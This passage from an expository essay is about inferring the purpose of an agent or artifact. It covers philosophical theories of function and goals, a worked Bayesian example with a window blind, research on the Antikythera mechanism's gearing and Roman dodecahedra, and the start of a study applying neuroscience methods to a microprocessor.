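# Inferring the purpose of an agent or artifact from its capabilities and environment

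## What it means to infer a purpose

Inferring a purpose means working out what a thing is for, or what it is trying to bring about, without being told. Archaeologists do this with instruments they dig up, biologists with organs, infants with the people around them, and machine-learning researchers with programs whose goals nobody wrote down. The evidence may include the thing's parts, its behaviour and its surroundings, though some of this is usually missing. The observer also needs a set of purposes worth considering and some idea of what the evidence would look like under each.

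"Purpose" is the general term for both functions and goals. A function is the purpose of an artifact or one of its parts. A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about, and an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals (a thermostat is a borderline case). Even with these definitions, "what is it for?" can mean at least four different questions, and an observer can answer one correctly and another incorrectly.

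### Four senses of purpose

An object can have a use that no maker planned. Someone may bring a shell home from the beach to hold down papers, and a path may form only because people keep walking the same line from the kitchen to the vegetable garden. Such cases are a problem for most people's first answer, that an object's purpose is what its maker intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, philosophers usually define an artifact as an object that someone makes intentionally to accomplish some purpose. This definition suits a claw hammer, but it suits the shell less well and has trouble with the path. A. W. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, goes further and calls the idea that function depends on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed". Daniel Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, treats the inventor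 as one more user, though a well-informed one. For example, an inventor can set out to build a new kind of alarm clock and produce something that is useful, at best, as a paperweight.

In a second sense, a thing's purpose is the effect it was selected for, which explains why the thing is there. Larry Wright formulated this idea in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports it, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Wright meant this to cover both hearts and hammers, and Christopher Boorse and others criticized it for being so broad. Later accounts still defined function by a thing's history but tied it to natural selection. Ruth Millikan (1989) defends one of them in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Very roughly, a thing has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy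 of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F. A thing can also derive a function from its producer, if the producer's own function was to get F done by making things of that sort.

On this view, a can opener that doesn't work still has the function of opening cans, and a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. But if scattered molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the organ in the double's chest would have no function, because it has no history. This is a problem for inferring functions from objects alone, since two physically identical things could differ in function and no inspection would reveal it. Millikan answers that nothing nearly so intricate has ever arisen by accident. Present structure is therefore a reliable sign of the right history, just as red litmus paper is a reliable sign of acid without being what makes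 something acidic. This reply works well for hearts and clocks, but much less well for simple objects that accident can produce, such as a chipped stone.

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) defines function without appeal to history. He explains a system's complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts, organised in a certain way. An assembly line can make its product because each station can do its own task and the tasks are done in the right order. A part's function is whatever it contributes to such an explanation. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how the body moves food, oxygen and waste around. It also makes a noise, but no serious explanation of anything the circulatory system does relies on the noise. Cummins grants that one could analyse the system's capacity to throb audibly, with the heart as noise-maker, but replies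 that an analysis is worth having only to the extent that the parts are simpler than the whole and different in kind from it. Function is therefore a matter of degree, which he admits may be philosophically disappointing.

This third sense requires the least from an observer who has only the object. Cummins mentions "devices dug up by archaeologists" among the things whose designer or use is unknown, so a theory of how they work should not depend on either. But this sense assigns functions too broadly and cannot account for malfunction. Millikan points out that clouds have the function of making rain relative to an account of the water cycle, yet have no purpose. And on this view, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood has not malfunctioned but simply lacks the function, an objection described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

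Cummins describes a stone that has a purpose in one sense but not in another. A visitor to a ruin asks why an upright stone is there, and a companion explains that it is the pointer of a sundial. The stone is actually a fragment of the building that fell onto a zodiac mosaic and stuck, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. The companion correctly explains what the stone does for its users but wrongly supposes that somebody put it there.

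### Three stances, and goals that predict

The fourth sense concerns behaviour. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but there are far too many variables, so in practice people keep it for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, one follows the program through, assuming that each part will do its job, and the prediction fails if something breaks. The best chess programs were already too complicated for even their own designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, from which one credits the machine with goals, such as checkmate, and with information about the board, then works out the most rational move. This prediction fails if the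 machine breaks or if its design is poor, since it assumes that the design is close to optimal.

In this sense, a system has a goal if crediting it with that goal, along with suitable beliefs, predicts its behavior better than any other available method. Dennett insists that a thing is an "intentional system" only relative to someone trying to predict it, and that whether a computer *really* has desires does not affect the calculation used to predict its behavior.

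However, we can only attribute goals and beliefs together. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, it will head for the cheese. We explain this by its desire for cheese, its desire to avoid cats, and its belief about where each is. But if the mouse mistakes the cat for cheese and the cheese for a cat, the same run means that it is seeking cats. Dennett accepts this circularity. He suggests that we could base our account of the goals and beliefs of unfamiliar creatures on another planet on what they need to survive, regularities in their behavior, and an assumption that natural selection has designed them well. Of these, an observer can directly see only the regularities.

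### One coin detector, four answers

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, gives an example to which all four senses can be applied. The coin detector in an American drinks machine accepts quarters and rejects other things. Someone ships one to Panama, where it also accepts quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984. These have a different design from US quarters but the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, since American mints struck them from the same stock.

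The coin detector's makers intended it to detect US quarters, and nothing that happens in Panama changes that, but what it was chosen for may well have changed. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then on Dennett's view, and Millikan's as he reads her, detecting them is its function from the first coin onward, and a US quarter now counts as a slug. If it arrived by mistake, accepting its first quarter-balboa doesn't give it that function, though it may acquire the function as soon as somebody notices how useful it is. Its function in Cummins's sense is its contribution to the larger system, which is much the same in both countries, since it lets the machine release a drink only when a suitable coin goes in. An observer who cares only about prediction will do best to treat its goal as accepting anything with the physical properties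 of a quarter, including any slug that is similar enough. That is a minimal goal, and the design stance would predict the detector's behavior just as well.

The machine's mechanism stays the same throughout. Someone could take it apart in Panama City and learn exactly which objects it accepts, but still not know which acceptances are errors, because that depends on facts outside the machine about owners and purchases.

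Dennett reports that his opponents, including Jerry Fodor and John Searle, accept all this for a coin detector but not for minds. They hold that there is always a fact about what a person really believes or means, whether or not anyone can find it out. Dennett thinks people are like the detector in this respect, only more elaborate. The dispute matters for inference when two accounts of an agent's goals both fit everything there is to know about it. Dennett's view allows that neither account may be wrong, while on his opponents' view the observer merely lacks evidence.

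### States, actions and rewards

Computer scientists have terms for the behavioural sense that make the problem easier to state, and a motorised window blind can illustrate them. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the brightness of the sky, the temperature of the room and whether the blind is up or down. An *action* is something the device can do, here raising the blind, lowering it or leaving it alone. The *environment dynamics* are the rules by which actions and outside events change the state. For example, the motor lowers the blind, and the sun sets whatever the motor does. A *policy* gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state, such as "lower the blind whenever the light passes a certain level".

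A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action to represent what the agent is trying to achieve. If the blind is there to protect paintings, states with sunlight on the wall get low numbers. If it is there to keep the room cool, warm states get low numbers. The observer uses these numbers to write down a goal precisely enough to calculate with, and they need not exist inside the device.

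An observer sees an agent's actions, which are samples of its policy, but never its reward function. Planning derives a sensible policy from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, recovering a reward function from behaviour, which is harder because many reward functions lead to the same actions. For example, someone who lowers a blind on a sunny day may be protecting the paintings or keeping the room cool.

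### What capabilities reveal

Even before the device does anything, its *capabilities* (what it can sense and what it can change) rule out some purposes. It can respond only to what its sensors detect, so a blind with a light sensor and no thermometer cannot behave differently on hot and cold bright days unless the light also differs. Actuators limit what the device can bring about. For example, a motor that moves a blind cannot water plants.

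A usual step in inferring a thing's purpose is to ask what it would be good at. Dennett describes a dispute over the *cerce*, a device that medieval builders used somehow in putting up cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc took it for a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen objected that it would not have been strong enough when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults do not have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template. Fitchen used both the device's capabilities and the traces in its surroundings to argue that it would have been bad at the proposed job.

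Another of Dennett's examples shows a weakness in the principle. He remarks that old-fashioned flat irons are much better as bookends than at ironing clothes, at least compared with modern alternatives. An observer who asked only what the object does best would classify it as a bookend. To infer that it was made for ironing, the observer would need to know some history and ask what it was good at *compared with what was available when somebody made it*. Dennett can accept the bookend classification because he thinks present use counts as much as past intention, but an archaeologist who wants to know what the maker intended can't.

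Purpose is harder to infer from the capabilities of a general-purpose machine. Dennett writes that Turing and von Neumann might disown the use of their computing machine as a word processor, but it would still be a marvellous one. The same hardware can keep accounts or play chess, depending on the program. An observer with a complete list of the computer's parts would know that it can do an enormous range of things, but very little about which of them anybody wants. A narrow set of capabilities is therefore much better evidence of purpose than a broad one, though even a narrow set isn't conclusive.

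In 2005, researchers in artificial life proposed *empowerment* as a measure of how broad an agent's capabilities are. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own sensor readings some number of steps later. Suppose the blind's light sensor sits inside the room and the blind has two positions. Empowerment is one bit at noon, when the choice of position clearly changes the next reading, and zero on a dark night. If the sensor is outdoors, empowerment is zero at all hours, even though the motor can still darken the room, because the measure counts only influence that the agent's own sensors register. Empowerment does not measure which outcomes the agent is after. Programs that maximise it will balance a pole on a moving cart although nobody has told them the task, and an observer would naturally mistake keeping the pole upright for their goal.

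### Bayes' rule and the window blind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence from design with evidence from behaviour. Each candidate purpose starts with a *prior*, its probability before the evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if that purpose were the true one. Multiply the two for each candidate, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

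$$P(\text{purpose} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{purpose}) \times P(\text{purpose})}{\text{sum of the same product over all purposes}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, an observer finds a box with a light sensor, no thermometer and a motor that moves a window blind. Three purposes seem equally likely before considering the design: shading paintings, cooling the room, and giving privacy at night. The probability of this design is 0.8 if the box is for shading paintings. It is 0.2 if the box is for cooling, since one would expect a thermometer, and 0.6 if it is for privacy, since a light sensor can detect dusk. Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and dividing each likelihood by their total of 1.6 gives the posterior probability of each purpose.

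Then the observer sees the blind close at noon on a sunny day. That has probability 0.9 if the box is for shading, 0.9 if it is for cooling, and 0.1 if it is for privacy.

| Purpose | Prior | Likelihood of the design | After the design | Likelihood of closing at noon | After noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shading paintings | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Cooling the room | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1875 |
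| Privacy at night | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |

The noon observation nearly rules out privacy but does not help separate shading from cooling. Shading was four times as probable as cooling before noon and still is afterwards, and that ratio comes entirely from the missing thermometer. With more sunny noons, the probability of privacy would shrink towards zero, while shading and cooling would settle at 0.8 and 0.2. An answer is *unidentifiable* from the available kind of evidence when no amount of that evidence can settle the question.

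The box has no thermometer, so it will lower the blind on a cold, bright day in January just as it does in July, whatever its maker intended. Testing it in winter therefore can't show whether it was meant to keep the room cool, even though a person with that aim would leave the blind up. A dull day might be a better test, because light too weak to warm a room can still fade a painting. If the blind closed then, it would look more like protection for the pictures.

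This calculation assumes that the box's purpose is one of the three on the list. Suppose the box is there to keep glare off a television. That purpose was not on the list, so its prior was zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero times any likelihood is still zero. The omission doesn't show in the table either, because the last column adds up to one regardless. If the observer had included glare, with the same likelihoods as shading and four equal priors, the probability of shading would have been about 0.43 instead of 0.75. The observer could reserve some probability for "something else", but would then have to estimate how likely a light sensor and a blind closed at noon would be if the purpose were something else, and there is no good way to do that without specifying the purpose.

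## Reading the Antikythera mechanism's function from its parts

In 1901, divers at a Roman shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera brought up a corroded lump about the size of a phone book. It fell apart some months later, revealing bronze gearwheels. Historians believed that the ancient Greeks had made gears only for crude mechanical jobs, and most scholars thought the object too complex to be as old as the rest of the cargo. Most people therefore didn't consider that it might be an astronomical calculator.

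Archaeologists sometimes call explaining such an object reverse engineering. *Comment on Gabriel Moshenska* (Finn, 2016) quotes Moshenska's definition of the term as reasoning backwards from an artifact to the problem it was designed to solve. This assumes that the artifact was designed to solve a problem, which is safer to assume for some objects than for others.

### Counting teeth

The German philologist Albert Rehm was the first to recognise the mechanism as an astronomical calculator, around 1905. On one fragment he found the numbers 19, 76 and 223, according to Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets*. All three were used in ancient astronomy. Nineteen years are almost exactly 235 lunar months (a lunar month runs from one full moon to the next), so after 19 years the Moon's phases fall on the same dates again. This is the Metonic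 cycle, and the 76-year cycle is a Greek refinement of it. Eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, a period called the Saros.

Rehm never published these notes, and it was the historian of science Derek de Solla Price who made sense of some of the gears. In 1974, with the help of X-rays by the radiologist Charalambos Karakalos, Price described 27 gears in the main fragment and estimated how many teeth each had once had. If a gear with 64 teeth drives one with 38, the second turns 64/38 times for each turn of the first, and a train of gears multiplies such fractions together. One turn of the mechanism's main wheel stands for a year. A train leading from it gives

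$$\frac{64}{38} \times \frac{48}{24} \times \frac{127}{32} = \frac{254}{19}$$

The Moon circles the sky 254 times in 19 years relative to the stars, so a pointer at the end of this train follows the Moon through the zodiac. One wheel in the train has 127 teeth, which is half of 254 and a prime number. Someone building a mill or a hoist would have no obvious reason to cut a wheel with that many teeth.

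Michael Wright, a curator at the Science Museum in London, and the computer scientist Allan Bromley used the first three-dimensional X-rays of the mechanism to show that Price had other parts of the layout wrong. Much better images came in 2005 from X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many separate X-rays. In *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006) used it to examine the fragments layer by layer. To count the teeth of a broken gear, they measured the angles of the surviving tips and worked out what number of evenly spaced teeth fitted them best.

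The tomography also doubled the amount of legible text. One phrase, "spiral divided into 235 sections", identified the upper dial on the back as a Metonic calendar. In *Decoding an Ancient Computer*, published in Scientific American, Tony Freeth describes the inscriptions as essentially an instruction manual. Most of that manual is lost, and nobody could read much of the rest until Price and Wright had already worked out a good deal from the gears.

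### Why 223 teeth?

The lower dial on the back is a spiral of four turns. Freeth estimated from the surviving pieces that it once had between 220 and 225 divisions, which made 223 the obvious candidate. Small groups of symbols appear between the divisions, and nearly all of them include Σ or H, the initials of the Greek words for Moon and Sun. The groups are one, five or six months apart, as eclipses are. When Freeth and his colleagues compared the 16 surviving groups with modern calculations of eclipses between 400 and 1 BC, they found 121 starting dates that matched the sequence exactly.

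A pointer on this dial has to make four turns in 223 months. As there are 235 months in 19 years, its speed in turns per year must be

$$\frac{4 \times 235}{19 \times 223}$$

Because 223 is prime, no combination of smaller wheels can produce a gear ratio containing it, so some wheel must have 223 teeth or a multiple of 223. The main fragment has a large wheel at the back that had no function in earlier models. Karakalos estimated that it had 222 teeth, Wright revised the count to 223, and the astronomer Mike Edmunds confirmed Wright's figure. With one lost gear added, this wheel could drive the eclipse pointer.

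If the wheel was for the eclipse cycle, it would almost certainly have 223 teeth. If its maker had some other purpose and just wanted a large wheel with between 200 and 250 teeth, the chance of 223 would be about 1 in 50, assuming every number was equally likely. The chance would probably be lower, since a maker with a free choice would prefer a number that is easier to mark out, such as 240. A count of 223 therefore favours the eclipse cycle by fifty to one or more. If the count could be wrong by one tooth either way, the ratio drops to about 17 to one.

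But this calculation is too generous, because it counts only matches to the eclipse cycle, when matches to other astronomical numbers would also have seemed significant. The same range contains 235 (the months in the Metonic cycle), and 239 and 242 (two other ways of counting the Moon's circuits in one eclipse cycle). A wheel with a tooth count chosen at random from that range would come within one tooth of some lunar number nearly a quarter of the time. The tooth count on its own is therefore fairly weak evidence. It becomes convincing because 223 also fits the dial, the spacing of the symbols and the number that Rehm had read on a fragment a century before.

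The same wheel carries a group of small gears that seemed pointless at first, because they all appeared to have 50 teeth and so would pass on rotation unchanged. Wright had noticed that a pin on one gear fits into a slot in another, and that the two turn on axes about a millimetre apart, which makes the output run alternately fast and slow. He rejected the idea that this modelled the Moon, but Freeth realised that a model of the Moon needs this variation, since the Moon's speed across the sky changes in the same way.

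The place where the Moon moves fastest itself goes round the sky about once in nine years, so the wheel carrying the small gears has to turn at that rate. The Moon returns to its fastest point 239 times in 223 lunar months. The required speed, in turns per year, is therefore

$$\frac{254}{19} - \frac{235}{19} \times \frac{239}{223} = \frac{477}{4237} \approx 0.11258$$

The number 477 is 9 × 53, and Wright had already estimated that one of the gears in the train had 53 teeth. Nobody would choose 53 for convenience, because it is an awkward number to divide a circle into. Freeth and colleagues call the count "powerful confirmation" of their model, which seems fair, because they needed this number for the Moon's motion and Wright had arrived at it without their theory.

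Gear ratios and scale divisions were not enough to identify the purpose of every dial. Inside the Metonic spiral is a small dial with four quadrants, which the team first thought showed the 76-year cycle (four times 19 years). Then Freeth read the word "NEMEA" beside one of the quadrants, and the historian Alexander Jones explained that it meant the Nemean Games. The names of other games followed, including the Olympics, all held every two or four years. Four quadrants fit both the 76-year cycle and a four-year cycle of games, so the team needed the inscriptions to tell which one the dial showed.

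### Rebuilding the lost front

Most of the gearing at the front is missing. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs it from an inscription describing a display of the planets, some holes and broken pillars on the main wheel, and the numbers 462 and 442, which appear in the inscription's passages about Venus and Saturn. These numbers fit very accurate planetary periods, 289 cycles of Venus in 462 years and 427 cycles of Saturn in 442 years. The Babylonians also had an accurate period for Venus, 720 cycles in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime, and a wheel with that many teeth would not have fit. The numbers 289 and 462 have only small prime factors (17 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11), so small wheels are enough.

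For the other planets, whose numbers are unreadable, the team looked for periods that were accurate, had small factors and shared some of those factors, so that several planets could use the same wheel. Mercury's period, 1,513 cycles in 480 years, shares the factor 17 with Venus's. The approach also strengthened an earlier suggestion that a stray gear with 63 teeth belonged to the Venus mechanism, since 63 shares the factors 3 and 7 with 462, the number of years in Venus's period.

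"A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism" says that very few designs would fit all the evidence, but that its model cannot be claimed as a replica. No direct physical evidence supports one of the model's pointers, which shows where the Moon crosses the Sun's path. The model also assumes that the designer shared wheels between gear trains, an assumption supported by the sparing use of wheels in the surviving gearing at the back. If the designer used wheels less sparingly for Mercury than for the Moon, the model's gearing for Mercury is probably wrong.

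### 354 holes or 365?

A ring of small holes under the calendar scale on the front was probably used to fix the scale in different positions. Only part of the ring survives. In 2006, Freeth and his colleagues put the original number of holes at 365, with a possible range of 363 to 365. That suited the scale, which carries the names of the Egyptian months, because the Egyptian year had twelve months of 30 days plus five extra days. In 2020, Chris Budiselic and colleagues published better measurements and argued for 354, the number of days in twelve lunar months.

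Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, applied Bayes' rule to the same measurements. They assumed that the maker spaced an unknown number of holes evenly round a circle of unknown radius, and that the ring later broke into pieces that shifted and turned slightly. They used 79 holes in six pieces. Each piece has three unknowns (two for its displacement and one for its rotation) and the whole ring has four (the number of holes, the radius, and the typical sizes of two kinds of error), which makes 22 in total. They used a computer to explore which combinations of values would make the measured positions probable, then averaged over the other 21 unknowns to get a probability for each possible number of holes.

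The holes stray from the circle by only about 0.03 mm, but from their proper places along it by about 0.13 mm, as one would expect if the maker had scratched a circle with dividers and then punched holes along the groove. A model that treats the two kinds of error as one leaves the number of holes about three times as uncertain as a model that separates them.

The damage might have displaced the holes next to cracks, so Woan and Bayley repeated the analysis without the holes at the ends of each piece and without the two shortest pieces.

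| Number of holes | Probability, all data | Probability, trimmed data |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 0.078 | 0.206 |
| 354 | 0.192 | 0.271 |
| 355 | 0.282 | 0.225 |
| 356 | 0.248 | 0.117 |
| 360 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

With all the data, 354 is about 229 times as probable as 360. Woan and Bayley say only that it is "vastly more probable" than 365, but their formula implies odds of roughly thirty billion to one. 365 does look very unlikely, but that figure is too extreme to take literally. It depends on the far tail of a bell curve, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, perhaps because of an unnoticed crack or holes the maker spaced unevenly, would affect the odds much more than anything in the tail.

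The evidence for exactly 354 is weaker. With all the data, 355 does better, and 354 stands out because it has a meaning in a calendar. Woan and Bayley didn't take that meaning into account, since they gave every number the same prior. An observer who thinks the maker must have had a calendar in mind can reasonably do so, but is then using a purpose to choose the number and cannot also use the number as new evidence for that purpose.

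Another difficulty is that the scale above the holes has Egyptian month names on it. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?*, a reconstruction from later in 2024, still gives the ring 365 holes.

### A machine that may have jammed

The evidence so far concerns what the gears would do if they turned. In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) used a simulation to test whether they could turn. The mechanism's teeth are plain triangles, unlike the curved teeth of modern gears, which keep the motion smooth. The triangular shape alone made almost no difference to the pointers. Problems arose when they added the irregularities that Edmunds had measured in the tomography: wheels mounted slightly off centre and unevenly spaced teeth.

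Of 30 simulated runs, 90% jammed. On average, the gear train that drives the Moon pointer stopped after 129 days on the dial, the eclipse train after 121 and the Metonic train after 234. One turn of the handle moved the date by about 78 days, so the user would have turned it between one and a half and three times before a train stopped.

Szigety and Arenas conclude that either the machine never worked or its gears were originally better than Edmunds's measurements suggest. They prefer the second explanation. Two thousand years in the sea could have deformed the wheels, many of the gears are incomplete, and the scans may be too coarse to locate the tip of a tooth precisely. They had to guess how much of the error came from off-centre wheels, and they left out other defects that would have made jamming more likely. They also think it unlikely that anyone would build such a complicated machine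 if it didn't work. This argument is sensible, but it uses a belief about the object's purpose to correct the measurements of its parts.

If the machine did jam, accounts of function differ on whether it was still an eclipse predictor. It was if the maker's intention determines its function. It can also count as one on Millikan's account, because devices from a workshop whose job was to make eclipse predictors have that function even when they fail. On Cummins's account, the gears of a seized machine, like the damaged heart, lack their function because there is no prediction for them to contribute to. One could describe what each gear would contribute in an accurately made copy, but then the functions belong to the design, and the bronze object is only evidence of it.

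A wheel with 223 teeth is equally good evidence that the mechanism predicted eclipses whether or not the gears jam. But someone who could only watch the pointers would have seen them stop after a couple of turns. Even in a machine with errors just small enough to avoid jamming, the Moon pointer would typically stray by about 9.5 degrees, while the pin and slot alter its position by only about 6.5, so their effect would have been hard to see on the dial. Researchers know what the pin and slot, the most ingenious part of the mechanism, were for because they looked inside. Edmunds had found a similar problem with the Moon pointer, and concluded that the device was more of an educational display than a tool for precise prediction.

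### The Roman dodecahedron

Nobody knows what Roman dodecahedra were for, even though about 130 survive, compared with only one Antikythera mechanism. They are hollow copper-alloy objects, between 4 and 11 cm across, with twelve five-sided faces and a small knob at each corner. Each face has a round hole, and the holes differ in size. They date from the second to fourth centuries AD. Reported finds come from Britain, Gaul and other northern provinces, but not from Italy. They don't appear in any surviving Roman text or picture.

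Scholars have published more than fifty explanations for the dodecahedra. One is that a dodecahedron was a surveying instrument for estimating distances, but it has no scale to read. Another is that people knitted gloves on it, but the earliest known reference to that kind of knitting is from 1535, and a similar object with twenty faces lacks the holes a knitter would need. Some dodecahedra were found in coin hoards, so they may have been coin gauges, or their owners may simply have thought them valuable. Others have suggested that a dodecahedron was a fortune-telling device, a metalworker's test piece, or the head of a mace, though it is too light to be a mace head.

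Having 130 Roman dodecahedra to compare helps rule out some uses. They rarely show wear, which counts against heavy daily use, and they vary so much in size that a standard measuring tool is unlikely. The case that they have a proper function in Millikan's sense is even stronger than it is for the mechanism, because proper functions come from a history of copying and someone evidently kept copying the dodecahedra. But the copies all lack the same evidence. They have no writing, apart from a silver one from Geneva with the names of the zodiac signs on its faces, and nobody has found anything that their dimensions match in the way that the mechanism's 223-tooth gear matches the eclipse cycle of 223 lunar months.

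The dodecahedra also have no moving parts, so a wrong guess about one feature doesn't make the others harder to explain, as it does in the mechanism. If one of the 53-tooth wheels in the eclipse train had 54 teeth instead, the pointer would be about four months off by the end of each cycle, and the symbols on the dial would no longer match the sky. We have no comparable theory of the dodecahedra from which to work out whether widening a hole in one would impair its function, or how.

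### Wolfram on alien technology

Perhaps the mechanism was easier to explain because its makers were so like the people studying it. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has argued that recognising a purpose depends on this kind of likeness. In his 2022 essay *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines a spacecraft that sends a probe into a swirling storm on another planet. The storm changes in response, and the exchange soon resembles a conversation. The spacecraft also exchanges radio signals with Earth. Both exchanges are physical processes, and Wolfram holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple amounts to a computation as sophisticated as any other. If so, complexity cannot distinguish a machine from the weather. Something becomes technology only when people connect it to their purposes, and those change, so a treadmill would be hard to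 explain to someone from a few centuries ago.

Wolfram (2018), in *Showing Off to the Universe*, adds that one can always describe the weather as trying to even out temperatures, but that "without some larger cultural story" one cannot meaningfully say whether it really has that purpose. He reasons similarly about archaeology in *A New Kind of Science*, where he says that ideas about what old objects were for usually come from similar-looking objects in use today. He gives the Antikythera device as a very difficult case, in which identifying the purpose depends on tracing a long tradition of astronomical clocks and orreries (mechanical models of the planets).

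The match between the mechanism's gearing and the eclipse cycle revealed its function. Its complexity didn't, and neither did the mere presence of prime numbers, which, as Wolfram points out, many systems can generate without intelligence. But such a match is evidence of purpose only if the object has no ordinary physical reason to follow the cycle. The Sun, Earth and Moon also repeat their arrangement every 223 lunar months, and nobody thinks they are for predicting eclipses. Similarly, some corals grow in daily bands because daylight affects them. The Moon has no such effect on bronze, so its cycle most likely got into a gearwheel because somebody who knew about it put it there.

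Following that argument takes much less cultural knowledge than Wolfram suggests. Anyone who had kept records of eclipses from Earth could do it, even if they had never seen a clock. Price and Freeth did know about clocks and Babylonian astronomy, which no doubt saved them years. Reading the games dial, however, requires Greek and some knowledge of Greek festivals. Neither the gears nor the eclipses explain why anyone wanted the machine.

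The dodecahedron fits Wolfram's argument better. Everyone agrees that people made it on purpose, but without its cultural story nobody can say what the purpose was. Even so, a letter from an owner in Gaul might settle the question. Wolfram could reply that the letter would be the cultural story. But then his claim is only that we have lost the evidence of the purpose, which is weaker than claiming that there is no meaningful way to say whether there was one.

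### Whose idea of a sensible use?

In *Ritual and Rationality* (1999), the archaeologist Joanna Brück argued that archaeologists tend to call a find "ritual" when they can't see a practical use for it, and that their idea of what is practical comes from modern Western notions of rational behaviour. People in the past may not have separated the ritual from the practical. Those who buried an animal under a house may have thought it as practical as mending the roof.

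Much of the debate about dodecahedra follows the pattern she describes. People propose a gauge or a surveying tool, find that it doesn't quite work, and turn to religion or fortune-telling. But an object could be both a tool and sacred, and its owners might not have understood the question of which one it was.

Her doubt also applies to the mechanism, though less to what it calculated than to why people used it. *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (Freeth, 2014) describes how someone would look up an eclipse. In month 78 the dial predicts a solar eclipse in the first hour after dawn, and a letter there refers the user to a longer inscription giving the eclipse's direction, size and colour. People in antiquity often took eclipses as omens, and an owner might have consulted the dial for that reason, although a modern reader would see it as astronomy. Edmunds's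 view that the device was mainly educational rests partly on its inaccuracy, which would have bothered an astronomer more than someone looking for omens before starting a war.

*Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* presents a 2024 reconstruction with 365 holes. The builders of its working models often forgot to turn the calendar ring by one day every four years. The paper concludes that this could not have been the proper procedure and proposes a lost dial, with four lost gears, to keep count of the years. It fits the gears to holes in the main wheel, on which Freeth and colleagues mount some of the planets. The dial may have existed, but the argument for it relies partly on what the modern builders found inconvenient. A Greek owner could have kept a note of the year, or not minded being a day out.

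## A microprocessor studied as if its function were unknown

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a computer chip that engineers understand completely, pretended not to know how it worked, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it. Unlike the Antikythera mechanism, which survives only in broken pieces, the chip was intact, and the results could be checked against its known design. If those methods can't recover the design of a simple chip, there is less reason to trust what they seem to reveal about brains.

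The chip was the MOS 6502, which went on sale in 1975 and ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the packaging of several chips, photographed the silicon, and traced 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) and the connections between them. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. They could read the state of every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain.

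Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as "add the number in register A to the number in register B" (a register is a small store for one number). It decodes the instruction, switches on the adding circuit, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. The adding circuit consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would produce anything like this description. The simulation alone doesn't produce one. It predicts every voltage, so it succeeds completely from what Dennett calls the physical stance, but one could run it for years without learning that the chip adds.

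### What the recordings showed

Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into types by how they connect to each other. One type contained the transistors that hold a value between ticks of the chip's clock, and two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a one into a zero and vice versa. Jonas and Kording are unimpressed, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the sorting doesn't explain how the chip computes. That seems a little harsh, since the groups match real differences in what the transistors do.

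Neuroscientists often describe a nerve cell by its *tuning curve*, a graph of how its rate of firing changes with something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, and plotted the rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly connected with the pixel's brightness. They suspect that these transistors just switched on more often at some stages of the game than at others. Someone who found such curves in a brain might well have called the cells brightness detectors.

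Next, they looked for correlations in a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors act more or less independently. Yet a model that treated them as independent badly mispredicted how many would fire together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in nerve cells, and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. The transistors interact in a very simple way, but these statistics don't reveal it. The average activity of whole regions also looked a lot like brain waves, although the rhythms were by-products of the computation.

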